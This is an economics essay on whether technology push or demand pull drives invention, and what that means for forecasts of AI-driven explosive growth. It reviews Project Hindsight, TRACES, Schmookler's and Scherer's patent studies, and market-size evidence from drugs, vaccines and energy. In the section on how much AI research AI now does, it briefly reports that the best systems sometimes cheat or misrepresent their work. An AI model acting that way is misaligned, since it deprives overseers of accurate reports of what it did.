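# Demand-pull, technology-push and the growth effects of automated research

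## Two accounts of what drives invention, and the question for automated research

Technology push and demand pull are two explanations of which inventions people make and how fast they make them. Under technology push, the main cause is the supply of new knowledge, and products follow once scientists and engineers learn that something has become possible. Under demand pull, the main cause is expected sales, so firms research what they think buyers will pay for.

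The dispute is decades old, but it now matters for forecasts about AI. AI systems do part of the work of research, and some forecasters expect this to make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. Most of their reasoning concerns supply, meaning how much new technology automated research could produce. They usually assume that somebody will pay for the research, adopt the results and buy the extra output.

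### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists divide the development of a new technology into three stages. Invention is the first working idea, innovation is its first commercial use, and diffusion is its spread among users. The gap between invention and innovation often lasts decades, according to Fagerberg's *Innovation* (2003), a guide to the research literature. A firm that wants to sell an invention needs production skills, market knowledge, distribution and money, and the inventor may have none of these. Sometimes the invention also needs another technology that does not exist yet. Leonardo da Vinci had quite advanced ideas for an aircraft, but he lacked adequate materials and, above all, a power source, so the ideas could not be put into practice until the internal combustion engine was invented.

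Economists first proposed sequences like this three-stage one in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, notes that they have drawn far less criticism than the better-known "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research and then to development. The sequences do deserve some criticism. The first steam engines and aeroplanes were crude and unreliable, and Fagerberg cites an influential argument by Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg that improvements made after a product's introduction can matter more economically than the introduction itself. Many of those improvements come while the product is spreading. If that holds for the products of automated research, faster invention would deliver crude first versions sooner, but some later improvements would still come only as fast as people put the products to use.

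The economist Nelson (1959) argued that an invention changes the economy only after both producers and consumers have done something new, and that many inventors never find anyone to finance or make their inventions.

### Push, pull and the meaning of demand

The motor car is an example of technology push. People had long wanted a powered vehicle, and several firms and inventors had tried to sell cars driven by steam or electricity, but the car became a success when it acquired an internal combustion engine. Since the demand already existed, the new engine explains the timing, although the car's success also depended on cheap petrol. The standard example of demand pull is the railway industry, where the economist Jacob Schmookler found that peaks in patenting came after peaks in investment.

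Cantner and Guerzoni (2009), in *Innovation Driving Industrial Dynamics*, a survey of both literatures, separate two mechanisms by which sales may affect invention. The first is incentive. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 analysis, the reward for an innovation equals the extra margin per unit times the number of units sold. An improvement that adds $2 of margin per unit is worth $2 million a year in a market of one million units and $20 million in a market of ten million, although the research costs the same in both. The second is information, because customers with well-defined problems show firms what to work on. The two mechanisms are separate, since a firm could have plenty of incentive without knowing what to make, or the reverse.

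Much of the older debate used the word "demand" too loosely. In economics, demand is the quantity that buyers are willing and able to pay for at a given price. Need is a looser concept, since a sick person with no money needs medicine but adds nothing to the demand for it. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed the studies that had named demand as the dominant influence on innovation and found that most of them used a notion of "demand factors" broad enough to include quite different influences. In 1982, Giovanni Dosi added a related objection, which Cantner and Guerzoni regard as fundamental to the case against those studies. He argued that human needs are practically limitless, so every successful product meets one of them, and the need cannot explain why that product appeared instead of another, or why it appeared when it did.

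However, the strict definition is hard to apply to a really new product, which has no market before it exists and therefore no demand curve. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, conclude that innovations respond to needs that are vaguer than market demand. An inventing firm can act only on a guess about future sales, so the sensible version of demand pull refers to expected sales. The distinction between need and demand also matters for AI forecasts. Growth requires buyers who have the money and choose to spend it on what the new technology can make, so it isn't enough that people will always want more.

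### Research as production

Growth economists treat research as a kind of production. Their ideas production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the amount of research effort and the stock of ideas already found. An elasticity measures how strongly output responds to an input. It is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% increase in the input raises output by 0.5%, and doubling the input raises output by about 41%.

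In the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the rate of new ideas depends mainly on two elasticities, one for the number of researchers and one for the stock of existing ideas. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A larger stock of ideas can raise or lower the rate, since old ideas are tools for finding new ones but the easy ideas are found first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that, across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the loss of easy finds has been strong enough that steady progress took an ever-growing research effort. Economists call this diminishing returns to research. Automated research adds to the effort. If software can do a researcher's work, the supply of researchers grows with computing power and with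 the quality of the software, which such research can itself improve. This loop speeds up by itself only if the added effort outruns the diminishing returns.

The effect of automating research also depends on what else research requires. Inputs are complements when one cannot easily replace another. Suppose a project needs six months of programming and then four months of experiments. If AI cuts the programming time to zero, the project takes four months instead of ten, which is two and a half times as fast. Further improvements in programming won't speed it up, because the experiments still take four months. The elasticity of substitution, written sigma, measures how easily one input can replace another. When sigma is below one, even an unlimited supply of one input cannot make up for a fixed supply of the other.

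### Explosive growth and hyperbolic growth

Growth rates are hard to judge by intuition, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires growth of about 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires about 16.6%. The other figures below use the same calculation; 2% is roughly the recent growth rate in advanced economies.

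| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The last row is the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires inflation-adjusted world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes rebounds from disasters.

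Writers often confuse hyperbolic growth with explosive growth. Explosive growth is very fast growth, whereas hyperbolic growth has a growth rate that keeps rising until the quantity in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology or AI capability. If r equals one, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If r is greater than one, growth is hyperbolic. With r equal to two, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and A becomes infinite after twenty years. An economy growing at a steady 30% a year is growing explosively but not hyperbolically, while hyperbolic growth may proceed at ordinary rates for decades. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential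 without reaching infinity in finite time, so a rising growth rate alone does not make growth hyperbolic.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity, and treats it as a sign that the equation omits some effect that must take over before that date. Much of the disagreement about automated research is about what that effect would be and how early it would begin.

### How much of AI research AI systems now do

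As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May and, by August, did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, but they sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and they still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. AI research is well suited to automation because the work is mostly digital and success is often easy to measure. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier, so the pace of automation in AI laboratories is a poor guide to the pace in drug development.

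### Four places where growth could be held back

Suppose that research does become cheap. Growth could still fall short for any of four reasons:

1. Research may need inputs that AI does not speed up.
2. Expected revenue may be too small to pay for the research.
3. Users may adopt the results slowly.
4. The extra output may find too few buyers.

Computing power for experiments is the most discussed input that could run short, along with training data, tasks that only people can do, and waiting time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and work outside software also requires running physical experiments and building supply chains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows in a formal model that tasks that still need humans would cap research even with unlimited computing power. These limits do not depend on customer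 demand, so a government that paid for every project and gave away the results would face the same shortage.

Revenue is a separate matter, because a firm must expect to recover the cost of even cheap research. Whether it can depends on appropriability, the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep as profit. Cheaper research lowers the sum a firm must recover, but it also lowers rivals' costs, and a lead that competitors can close in weeks may earn very little. Revenue matters most where growth depends on an economic feedback loop, in which sales pay for more computing, which yields better systems to sell. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investors currently pay for much of what AI laboratories spend. The loop therefore depends largely on expected revenue, which can sustain it for some time but presumably not indefinitely.

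Adoption mainly affects when the gains arrive, so slow adoption can rule out explosive growth without reducing the final gain. Suppose that automated research would eventually make the economy ten times larger. If firms and households absorb the change over 15 years, the economy grows 16.6% a year; if they take 30 years, it grows about 8% a year and ends up just as large. There is some sign that adoption is already slow. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But the same economists take seriously another possible explanation, which is that AI may improve quickly at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms and much less at the broad range of work that firms would pay for. In that case, the delay comes from the lack of a suitable product rather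 than from slow users.

A shortage of buyers would be a more lasting problem. People might reach satiation, the point at which they want no more of a good however cheap it is, or the people who want more might lack the income. Cantner and Guerzoni trace the second worry to Marx's idea that machinery raises productivity while low wages keep demand too low. Growth models commonly rule out this problem by assumption. In one of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the economy invests a fixed share of its output in AI workers and other capital, and the equations don't require a buyer for the rest. They do consider the objection that people may prefer goods made by humans. Moll and Imas go further and list "someone to buy the output" among the assumptions that double-digit growth requires. One reply is that every sale is somebody's income, so the money to buy the output must exist. Anyone who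 predicts a shortage of buyers has to explain why the people who receive that income would neither spend it nor invest it in something that adds to output.

Scarce research inputs limit supply, whereas revenue, adoption and buyers all involve the people who use or pay for what research produces. This division only partly matches the debate between technology-push and demand-pull, which is about what causes invention. Of the three limits involving users and buyers, only expected revenue directly affects invention, while adoption and final sales come afterwards. So even if science alone determines what gets invented, that is no reason to expect explosive growth, since adoption and sales could still limit it.

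## Case histories and patent counts

The original dispute between technology push and demand pull rested on two kinds of evidence, most of it from the 1960s and 1970s. Some researchers traced finished technologies back to what had prompted them. Others compared patent counts with buyers' spending. The dispute mattered to governments because demand pull, if true, weakens the case for funding basic research.

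### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and 1963, and its managers wanted to know whether the money had improved the weapons. *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft. For each system, a team of scientists and engineers looked for technology that the system's predecessor had lacked and traced it to the people who had developed it. They counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, as one "event". The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

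In 61% of the events, the researchers were working towards the requirements of a specific system, and more than 85% of the technological events came after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, occurred after development of the missile had started. The department began at least three of the systems after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed.

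The source of the money mattered too. Industry and the rest of the government spent about $6 billion on science and technology over the same years. If all research were equally likely to end up in a weapon, nearly 40% of the useful knowledge should have come from work that the Defense Department had not supported, but only about 5% did. These findings favour demand pull, although of an unusual kind, because the researchers had a single customer that told them what it wanted and paid them in advance. Hindsight is therefore better evidence that customers' problems guide research than that the prospect of sales motivates it.

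Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore recount the dispute over basic research in "Where does innovation come from?" (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). A 1966 draft of the first Hindsight report described the contribution of recent undirected research, meaning research done for its own sake, as very small. The National Science Foundation, which pays for such research, expressed concern. A milder sentence in the published version stated that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

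The foundation also commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules). Its teams looked back as far as the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events the teams traced were "non-mission" research, which they defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. Pirtle and Moore add that this research peaked 20 to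 30 years before the innovation, mostly before the period that Hindsight covered.

The difference in time span explains a good deal of the disagreement. According to figures that Pirtle and Moore take from TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at a specific application. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and only 21 of those would remain if the TRACES teams had ignored everything before the last 20 years. Of the other 30, between 19 and 30 would remain, depending on how many were development work done near the end. The non-mission share would then fall from 70% to roughly 41% to 53%, still far above Hindsight's result, in which basic science accounted for only a handful of the 710 events.

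The rest of the gap probably comes from what the two projects studied. Hindsight studied upgrades, such as the one from Minuteman I to Minuteman II, and counted only what was new in the later system, so it left out any science already used in the earlier one, however important. TRACES studied civilian technologies that were entirely new. Its teams also had more freedom in classifying events, so they may have counted some applied work as non-mission. Pirtle and Moore suspect that the five TRACES cases were almost chosen to show science leading to innovation.

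They also defend Hindsight's 20-year limit. In the systems Hindsight studied, events became scarcer more than five years before development began, so a longer search might have added little. That defence isn't entirely convincing, because the teams relied on old files and people's memories, both of which get worse with time.

Another problem with both projects is that counting events gives each one equal weight. Pirtle and Moore point out that one of Hindsight's few events in basic science was the invention of the transistor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself named transistor technology as one of four bodies of scientific work that many of the systems relied on. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew what problems the weapon designers had. The final report also concedes that people looking for a smaller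 and tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. On this evidence, customers can direct research towards their problems, but their money cannot substitute for knowledge that nobody has yet.

Hindsight also found that basic research aimed at a specific problem reached systems development about nine years after it was conceived, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. Automated research could shorten the time spent on research, but these delays also include years in which a result sat unused, and faster research would not necessarily shorten those.

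### Case histories of commercial innovations

Most studies of private firms supported demand pull. Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis (1969) collected 567 successful innovations from 121 American firms and interviewed people there about how each had started. Chidamber and Kon (1993) report the main result in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, a review of eight such studies. A technical opportunity was the primary factor in 21% of the innovations, a market factor in 45%, and a manufacturing factor in 30%. Myers and Marquis added the last two figures and concluded that three-quarters of the innovations were responses to demand.

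Counting the manufacturing cases as demand is doubtful. A factory manager who wants a cheaper way to make the same product has a need, but the firm's customers may not be asking for anything. Without these cases, demand accounts for less than half of the sample. That is still twice the share of technical opportunity, so the result holds, but less strongly.

Project SAPPHO, a British study published in the early 1970s, had a better design in one respect, because it included failures. The researchers compared pairs of innovations in chemicals and scientific instruments, one successful and one failed, and found that the successful firms had understood their users better. However, both innovations in a pair competed for the same market, so demand cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The design also left out products so new that they had no defined market, which Chidamber and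 Kon regard as the typical product of technology push. Two of the four best predictors of success were technical, namely the strength of the firm's research and its contacts with outside scientists.

Langrish and colleagues (1972) studied 84 British innovations that had won the Queen's Award, a government prize for industry. Firms had to apply for the prize, and those with no profit to show had less reason to do so. A more serious problem was that when the researchers gave each other the same sets of facts and asked where each innovation had originated, they got different answers. They suggested counting an innovation as need pull if a sales manager realises that the product needs a new property, but the classification could then depend on whether the sales manager or the chemist spoke first. Because of such disagreements, percentages like those of Myers and Marquis may be much less exact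 than they look.

The time span of a study matters here, as it did for the weapons. James Utterback (1974) pooled earlier studies and attributed 60 to 80% of innovations to market demand, but also found that eight to fifteen years usually passed between the appearance of the key information and its use. A study that covers only a few years will therefore tend to miss where the information came from. Casey (1976) used records from 1932 to 1972 to trace a single product, high-fructose corn syrup, and found its origin in medical research on how cells process food. Chidamber and Kon suggest that this difference in time span could partly explain why short studies of firms so often find demand pull. Demand still mattered for the corn syrup, which paid off because American food companies wanted something cheaper than sugar.

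### Schmookler's patents

Counting patents avoids having to ask what inspired each invention. Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) became the main quantitative case for demand pull. As Scherer restates the argument in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), Schmookler starts from the premise that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, and responds to profit. A larger market then attracts more invention, partly because each invention earns more and partly because more people work in that market and may run into a problem worth solving. Schmookler accepted that some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, were better at inventing because they had richer knowledge. But he thought this knowledge was adaptable, so demand determined where inventors applied it.

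Testing this requires sorting patents both by the industry that produces an invention and by the industry that uses it. If a machinery company invents a better loom, for example, the textile industry uses it. Schmookler expected the effect of demand to appear when patents were sorted by industry of use. He therefore concentrated on capital goods, the machines and equipment that firms buy to produce other things. He compared the number of patents useful to an industry with that industry's investment in new equipment.

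In time series such as the one for railways, patents followed investment, most closely with a lag of about two years. Schmookler's stronger evidence came from comparing up to 23 industries, including petroleum refining, glass, sugar, tobacco, railways and several branches of textiles, with data from 1936 to 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents. The relationship was roughly proportional, so an industry with twice the investment had about twice the patents.

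Schmookler then sorted a different set of patents, those of large corporations, by the industry where they originated. Across 14 broad industries, sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation. He attributed this to differences in the supply of knowledge between the industries that invent. Once the inventions flow to the industries that use them, he argued, those differences largely cancel out and demand determines the pattern.

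### Re-tests of the patent evidence

Schmookler's sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. It leaned towards old industries such as clothing and paper, and it contained only 6 to 8% of the patents issued to Americans and American companies around 1950. Scherer built a much larger sample from 15,112 patents issued to 443 large corporations between June 1976 and March 1977. Four students, among them a chemist and an electrical engineer, read every patent and recorded where the invention came from and who was likely to use it. After Scherer set aside consumer goods and inventions with very general uses, 8,875 patents remained in 245 manufacturing categories. Because each patent was classified by both origin and likely user, the two sides of Schmookler's comparison now came from the same sample.

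The percentages below are values of r-squared, the share of the differences in patent numbers that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

| Comparison between industries | Schmookler's patents | Patents of 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-goods inventions and investment, by industry of use | 85–92% | 54% |
| Inventions in materials and purchases of materials, by industry of use | Not tested | 15% |
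| All inventions and sales, by industry of origin | About 43% | 24% |
| The same, allowing for type of technology | Not tested | 81% |

Demand still mattered, but much less than Schmookler had found, and for materials it explained little. The relationship was also no longer proportional. The elasticity of capital-goods inventions with respect to investment was about 0.69, so an industry with twice the investment had about 61% more inventions. For materials, the elasticity was between 0.44 and 0.59. Schmookler's contrast between industry of use and industry of origin also weakened when Scherer used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very large industries. Investment then explained 38% of the variation by industry of use and sales explained 35% by industry of origin, a difference small enough to be chance.

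The last row of the table matters most to the dispute. Before looking at any results, Scherer had sorted the inventing industries into seven groups by how rich their technical knowledge seemed. Allowing for those groups raised the explained share from 24% to 81%. An extra $100 million of sales was associated with about one more patent in mechanical industries and eight to ten more in organic chemicals and electronics. A dollar of demand therefore drew far more invention from some industries than from others, as a supporter of technology push would expect. Scherer concluded that any adequate account had to include both demand pull and technology push, and that the main thrust of Schmookler's theory held for capital goods.

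Manufacturers made about three-quarters of the specialised capital-goods inventions they used, but the link with demand was slightly tighter for inventions that came from other industries. Demand can therefore prompt inventions outside the firm that has the problem. Cars, car parts and steel were exceptions to the correlation, with very high investment and few matching inventions. Scherer thought that car companies directed much of their research at styling and model testing, which yield few patents. Car assemblers spent $3.55 million on research for every patent, against an average of $588,000 in the whole sample, so a patent evidently does not represent the same amount of invention in every industry.

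The timing of the effect remained unclear. Scherer found the best fit with investment in 1974, when most of the inventions were probably made, rather than two years earlier. Inventors may have anticipated the demand, or the result may have been luck. Using investment from 1972 or 1973 made little difference, because an industry that invests heavily in one year usually does so in the next. Comparisons between industries are therefore a poor way to find out whether investment or invention came first.

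Alfred Kleinknecht and Bart Verspagen (1990) pointed out that large industries have more of almost everything, including investment and patents, so the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. When they allowed for size, the relationship weakened. A follower of Schmookler could reply that market size is the cause he had in mind, and that removing it removes the effect. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if large industries simply employed more engineers. For forecasting growth, it would be more useful to know what happens when a given market expands. Scherer tested this and found that industries with faster output growth drew somewhat more inventions. But adding both output growth and wage growth to the calculation raised the share of variation explained by only about two percentage points.

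Vivien Walsh (1984) looked at the order of events in the chemical industry and found no single pattern. Scientific discovery tended to lead early in a field's life, while demand had more influence once the market was established. This would help reconcile Schmookler's findings, which came largely from mature industries, with those of TRACES, which covered new technologies.

### Mowery and Rosenberg's objections

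By the late 1970s, demand pull had become the standard view among people who studied firms. Mowery and Rosenberg attacked the evidence for it in 1979. They accepted that demand was necessary for successful innovation but denied that it governed the process. Some of their objections apply to Schmookler's work as well as to the case histories, and some apply equally to the evidence for technology push.

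Their best-known criticism is that the studies confused need with demand. They proposed a stricter test, Chidamber and Kon report, under which demand pull requires a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, meaning that buyers want more of a product at the same price. When pocket calculators became cheap, sales rose enormously, but much of the rise came from better electronics lowering the price along an existing demand curve. A researcher who saw only the growing sales might have attributed the calculator to demand.

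Schmookler escapes only the first half of this charge, because investment is money that firms actually spent. Firms may still buy more equipment because better equipment has come on the market, in which case the technology caused the investment. Patents followed investment in the series, but a single breakthrough could produce that sequence too. For example, a much better locomotive could set off a boom in railway building, and engineers could patent hundreds of improvements to it a few years later. Investment would then come before most of the patents, even though an invention started the process. Economists later looked for changes in market size that had nothing to do with technology, partly to avoid this problem.

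Another objection is that researchers selected the successes. Every product that sold well had buyers, so a sample of such products will always seem to confirm the importance of demand, and it leaves out the needs that nobody has managed to meet. Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues (1975), in *Technological Innovation*, a review for the National Science Foundation, call the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention a half-truth because many felt needs have not yet led to inventions. The failures may also be biased. When money is short, managers are likely to start by cancelling projects without a clear market, and those are mostly the ones that began with a scientific idea.

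The same objection applies to the other side. TRACES began with five successful innovations, so it omits basic research that led nowhere, and Hindsight counted only research that ended up in a weapon. Schmookler's patent counts are less open to this objection because they include many inventions that never sold. Scherer's sample also includes 31 industries to which no capital-goods inventions were assigned. But patent counts still leave out research that produced nothing to patent, so they can't be used to measure how often research prompted by large markets failed.

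The studies of firms also largely left out basic research, as Mowery and Rosenberg complained, and this is a serious objection to Schmookler's work too. Scientists do not patent laws of nature, so patent counts include new machines but not the physics behind them. The best defence of Schmookler is the narrower claim that demand determines which industries receive inventions, given what scientists and engineers already know, even if it has little influence on how fast that knowledge grows. But we can then learn much less from his results about long-run growth, which depends on the total amount of invention as well as its distribution.

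Finally, Mowery and Rosenberg argued that some of the studies claimed to explain invention but dealt with diffusion. This criticism weakens Schmookler's work least, because he counted patents, which record inventions. But if most patents cover improvements that engineers make while a technology is spreading, patent counts will tend to follow sales whatever produced the original idea.

The studies of firms also had a problem of scale that better samples would not remove. They were well suited to explaining why one firm succeeded and another failed, but much of the argument was about why an innovation appeared when it did. If two instrument makers use the same new physics and only the one that listens to its customers succeeds, attention to demand explains which firm won, but the physics may explain why the instrument appeared in that decade.

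### The chain-linked model and cheaper research

In 1986, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg proposed the chain-linked model to replace both simple accounts. It begins with a firm that sees a possible market. The firm produces a first design, then a detailed design that it tests, then a version that it can manufacture, and finally distributes and sells the product. At every stage, people discover faults and send the work back to an earlier one, and complaints from users can restart the whole process. Designers can draw on science at any stage. When they meet a problem, they first try what is already known, and they turn to new research only if that fails. Occasionally a discovery leads directly to a new kind of product, as semiconductor physics did.

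Kline and Rosenberg's model fits the case histories better than a linear model running from science to market or from market to science. Hindsight's teams found engineers running into gaps in knowledge halfway through building a missile, and research to fill such gaps is the kind Kline and Rosenberg had in mind. But the model rules out very little. Because it lets every stage influence every other, it is compatible with strong demand pull, strong technology push or any mixture of the two, and it doesn't measure the strength of either.

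Neither the model nor the older studies can show what would happen if research suddenly became much cheaper. Schmookler and Scherer compared industries whose markets differed enormously in size, but which all hired from the same national supply of scientists and engineers at roughly the same wages.

Suppose again that an improvement adds $2 of margin per unit, and that its inventor stays ahead of competitors for five years. If the research costs $20 million, it pays only in markets of more than two million units a year. If AI cuts the cost to $2 million, that threshold falls to 200,000 units. The number of worthwhile projects could then rise sharply without any increase in demand, depending on how many markets fall between those sizes. But if competitors, whose research is also cheaper, catch up in six months, the inventor earns only $1 million even in a market of a million units a year,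 and the $2 million project no longer pays.

The closest thing to evidence on this point is Scherer's finding that chemical and electronics firms produced many more patents for each extra dollar of sales than firms in other industries. Where technical knowledge made invention easier, firms invented more, and ordinary demand was evidently enough to pay for it. But those industries had built up their laboratories, suppliers and customers over decades, whereas automated research might lower costs across many industries within a few years.

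## Natural experiments with markets and research funding

Schmookler's correlations left open whether large markets attract inventions or good inventions create large markets. To find out, economists have looked for natural experiments, in which events enlarge some markets but not others for reasons unrelated to science.

Suppose a new law enlarges the market for one group of products, and inventions in that group rise from 10 to 16 a year. Over the same period, inventions in similar products that the law does not affect rise from 10 to 12 a year. A general trend, such as better science, would explain an increase of two in both groups, so we would attribute the other four inventions a year to the law. This reasoning fails if scientists were already making faster progress on the affected products, or if companies lobbied for the law because they had something nearly ready to sell.

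The same method can test technology push. If a government funds one laboratory and narrowly rejects another that is just as good, the difference in their later results shows the effect of the funding.

### Drugs and vaccines

The ageing of the American baby boom, which drug companies did not cause, changed the market for many drugs. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn calculated how much people of each age spent on each of 33 categories of drugs. They then worked out each category's potential market size, meaning what its sales would have been if those spending patterns had stayed fixed and only the number and incomes of people in each age group had changed.

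Between 1970 and 2000, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use, and approvals of new drugs shifted in the same direction. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The figure was similar for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, and approvals of these drugs responded most strongly to market size five years later. Companies evidently anticipate future demand, which they have to do because 10 to 15 years pass between research and approval.

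An elasticity of four is hard to believe, since it implies that doubling a market brings sixteen times as many drugs. Acemoglu and Linn reply that actual sales grew by about 4% for every 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs were roughly proportional to actual sales. But they also acknowledge that people may have bought more partly because better drugs had arrived, which is the reverse causation that the demographic method was meant to rule out. The estimate is also fragile. When they gave every category equal weight, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell to 1.8, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

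In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker response. They had sales from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 and counted only drugs with new active ingredients. Because a good drug creates its own revenue, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. The average elasticity was 0.23. At that rate, companies need about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over a drug's lifetime to bring out one more drug. This is plausible because developing a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion, and production and marketing take up about half of revenue.

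Dubois and colleagues obtained elasticities from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the method. All are far below one, possibly because the cost per drug rises as the market grows. If companies enter a market until they only break even, total revenue equals total cost, so when revenue doubles and the number of drugs less than doubles, each drug must cost more on average. Companies may be spending more to outdo their rivals, or the easy discoveries may be gone, and the data can't separate these explanations. For the elasticity to be four, each extra drug would have to cost less than the last, which seems unlikely in the modern drug industry. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide to really new drugs. Several other studies that Dubois and colleagues review found elasticities of about 0.5.

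Vaccines offer a sharper test, because the US government changed the market on known dates. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three policies that affected six diseases:

- a fund, announced in 1986, that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits
- a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine
- a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination.

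She compared these diseases with 26 others for which companies were also testing vaccines. The number of trials for the six diseases had not been rising unusually fast before the policies, so a scientific advance probably did not prompt them.

Before the policies, companies started an average of about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, and the increase lasted until the data ended in 1999. Finkelstein could also estimate the extra sales from the hepatitis B and flu policies, which averaged about $308 million a year. Each trial represented about $16 million of spending, so the extra trials cost about 6 cents for every extra dollar of yearly sales. New approvals did not rise in the first six years, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease.

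The policies' effect on earlier-stage research is less clear. Finkelstein found no statistically significant increase in animal trials or patents. Her estimate for company patents was an extra 0.2 a year, which is large relative to the sample average of 0.27 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. She also judged that for most of the diseases, the new vaccines only took sales from existing ones and brought no benefit to society. The number of new products can therefore rise substantially without much effect on health or economic output.

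### Energy prices and the cotton shortage

When energy becomes expensive, inventions that save energy or supply it from new sources become more valuable. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used the price rises of the 1970s, which began with an oil embargo, to measure how American inventors responded. They responded quickly, applying for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

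*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports that the long-run elasticity of patenting with respect to energy prices was 0.35 across 11 technologies, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. However, patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns to research. As inventors made the easier discoveries, later patents cited new patents less often, which suggests that each invention gave the next inventor less to build on.

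Popp therefore added a measure of technology push, based on how often later patents cited existing ones. Energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strong effects. When Popp replaced the knowledge measure with a simple time trend, the effect of prices appeared negative, because falling returns to research hid the influence of demand. This is a good reason to study push and pull together. It also means that the 0.35 figure depends heavily on how well citations measure useful knowledge.

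A shortage can prompt invention, just as a high price can. During the American Civil War, British textile firms lost much of their supply of cotton from the Southern states and had to use lower-quality Indian cotton. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) finds that inventors responded by developing technologies suited to Indian cotton. Progress in British engineering did not cause the war, so this is unusually clean evidence that a change in the market can cause invention. As the machinery improved, Indian cotton became more useful, and its price relative to American cotton returned to the pre-war level even though it was now more plentiful relative to American cotton. The study measures which type of cotton inventors worked on and does not provide an elasticity comparable with those for drugs.

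### A market ten times larger

The table lists the elasticities, including Blume-Kohout and Sood's (2013) estimate of what happened when Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs. Dubois and colleagues review that estimate and are also the source of the elasticity for Finkelstein's study.

| Study | What changed the market | What the study counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the US population | New non-generic drugs | About 4 for potential sales, about 1 for actual sales |
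| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | Drugs with new active ingredients | 0.23 |
| Finkelstein | Three US vaccine policies | Vaccines on the market | 2.75 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug subsidies | Early-stage clinical trials | 2.8 |
| Popp | Energy prices | Energy technologies' share of US patents | 0.35 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Companies can respond to a larger market by testing candidates that are less likely to work, so the number of trials may rise much faster than the number of successful drugs. Popp's figure measures the response to a price, which isn't quite the same as the response to a larger market.

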